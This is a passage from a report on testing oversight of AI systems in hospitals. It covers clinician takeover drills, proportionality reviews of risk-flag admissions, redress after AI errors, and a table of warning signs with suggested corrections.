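To test reversibility, the hospital has to stop the system and see whether somebody can take over. Liu and Liu propose interrupting AI agents that manage care over weeks, both at random moments to establish a baseline and at moments when little recovery margin remains. They would time the takeover until a clinician has reconstructed the case and accepted responsibility for it.

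The tests would include both clinicians who have followed the case and clinicians who have never seen it. They would also vary the information clinicians receive: the patient's record alone, the record plus the agent's raw history, or the record plus a structured handover. If clinicians do well only with the structured handover, the hospital cannot let the agent run without one.

Averages can hide failures. Suppose a hospital decides that a clinician must take over from an agent within 30 minutes, and runs 20 drills. The median time is 12 minutes, but four drills last more than an hour, all at night. Clinicians meet the 30-minute limit in 80% of drills (95% interval 58% to 92%). Because all four long delays happen at night, the hospital probably needs better night cover.

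A drill can use a copy of a patient's record, so the agent can keep working on the real case. The phone call to the on-call doctor should be real, because a simulation cannot show whether she answers. She must be able to end the drill immediately if a real patient needs her. Liu and Liu would also test what happens when the usual communication route or the supervisory software fails.

The lesion clinic needs a different drill. One evening, a manager could ask the person responsible for pausing the tool to pause a test copy. Staff could then work without the software for a session and use the version record to find every patient affected by a chosen update. If the search takes three weeks, the clinic will find out before a patient's cancer care depends on it.

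### Would a milder response have served?

The hospital can test proportionality by reviewing past cases. Suppose two clinicians and a former psychiatric inpatient examine 50 admissions that followed a suicide-risk flag, seeing only what staff knew at the time. If they conclude that home visits would have been enough in 15 cases, the estimated share of disproportionate admissions is 30%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 44%.

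This is still a judgement, because when a patient is admitted and comes to no harm, the admission may have saved her or she may never have needed it. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomisation where it is ethical and feasible. Otherwise, a hospital can introduce a response in stages or compare patients just above and below a cut-off, much as the REACH VET evaluation did.

A hospital might randomly assign patients to a phone call or a home visit when clinicians are unsure which is better, though randomly assigning compulsory admission would rarely be acceptable. Suppose 200 people receive each response, and 10 in the phone group (5%) and 8 in the home-visit group (4%) have a crisis. The difference could easily be due to chance, but this does not show that calls work as well, because the 95% interval runs from about three percentage points in favour of calls to five points against them.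 Narrowing the interval to two points either side of the difference would take more than 800 people per group. Before the trial, the hospital should decide how much worse a milder response can be and still be acceptable.

It should also count milder responses that failed. If it measures only unnecessary admissions, it can get a perfect score by admitting nobody.

### Redress after an error

Hardly anyone has tested what happens to patients after an AI error. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, published in November 2026, reviewed 28 reports and found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI-related error. None of the reports compared ways of assigning responsibility or tested how an organisation responded to an incident.

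Much of the reviewed evidence came from stored records, invented cases or laboratory robots. Thirteen reports clearly described systems that act in several steps, adapt to new information and use tools or hand cases over. Only two of those reports evaluated live work between nurses and AI. One was a trial of a hospital reception chatbot that called in a nurse when it detected uncertainty. The chatbot failed to flag 6 of 40 uncertain or potentially harmful responses (15%), though the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

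The review's search ended on 10 September 2026, and the gap still appears to be open. In a November paper, Poursoltan and colleagues say that accountability claims may need further measurement beyond the scope of their framework. Liu and Liu's November paper describes how to test takeovers but reports no results. The Kenyan audit traced harmful advice through to the patient's notes and outcome but found no harm, so there was no redress to measure.

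A hospital could test its safeguards without waiting for a published method by reviewing its last 50 confirmed errors. For each error, it would check how long staff took to tell the patient, whether treatment changed while that could still help, whether anyone repaid the patient's costs, and whether staff looked for other patients affected by the same problem. The review would miss errors that nobody discovered, so it would probably make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

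### Signs of failure and what to do about them

Hospitals can watch for signs of trouble between tests. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* treats rising complaints, patterns of overrides and persistent concerns in one group of patients as reasons to start a review. Each sign in the table could have an innocent explanation, so none of them proves that something is wrong.

| Sign | Likely causes | Corrections |
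|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | An accurate system, or reviewers without the time or authority to object | Plant errors; audit agreements; reduce caseloads |
| Reviewers catch errors but also reject many correct outputs | No reliable way to check | Automated comparison; a short checklist |
| Staff override an order but it goes ahead | The override does not reach the pharmacy or ward | Connect the systems; require confirmation of each cancellation |
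| Appeals from only some groups | Unclear notices, no interpreters, fear of worse care | Telephone objections; advocates; review of a random sample without an appeal |
| Reversals that arrive after treatment | One deadline for every case | Deadlines based on the illness; a pause in treatment where that is safe |
| Takeovers that succeed only by day | Thin night cover; unclear responsibility | A named backup; less authority for the system at night |
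| Staff rarely step down an intrusive response | No milder service available; no scheduled review | Fund the alternative; end the measure unless someone renews it |
| The same error keeps returning | Reports do not reach the developer | A named owner and a deadline for each repair |

The evidence for these corrections is uneven. *Development and validation of a checklist* found that a checklist helped physicists detect more errors in automated radiotherapy plans. Participants strongly disliked the length of the first version, but a much shorter one worked about as well. The paper also cites a study in which a physicist's review alone found 63% of errors, while several different checks together found 97%. Adding a different kind of check may help more than urging one reviewer to concentrate.

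Participants in Court and colleagues' study reached a similar view when they discussed the missed margins. They ranked safer default settings and alerts at the moment of entry above training and user guides, but nobody has tested that ranking yet.

After any correction, the hospital should repeat the test with new kinds of error. One physicist in Court and colleagues' study had never queried a margin, but began to do so after the researchers drew attention to the problem. A second test on margins would have shown an improvement, even if she still missed every error that nobody had mentioned.
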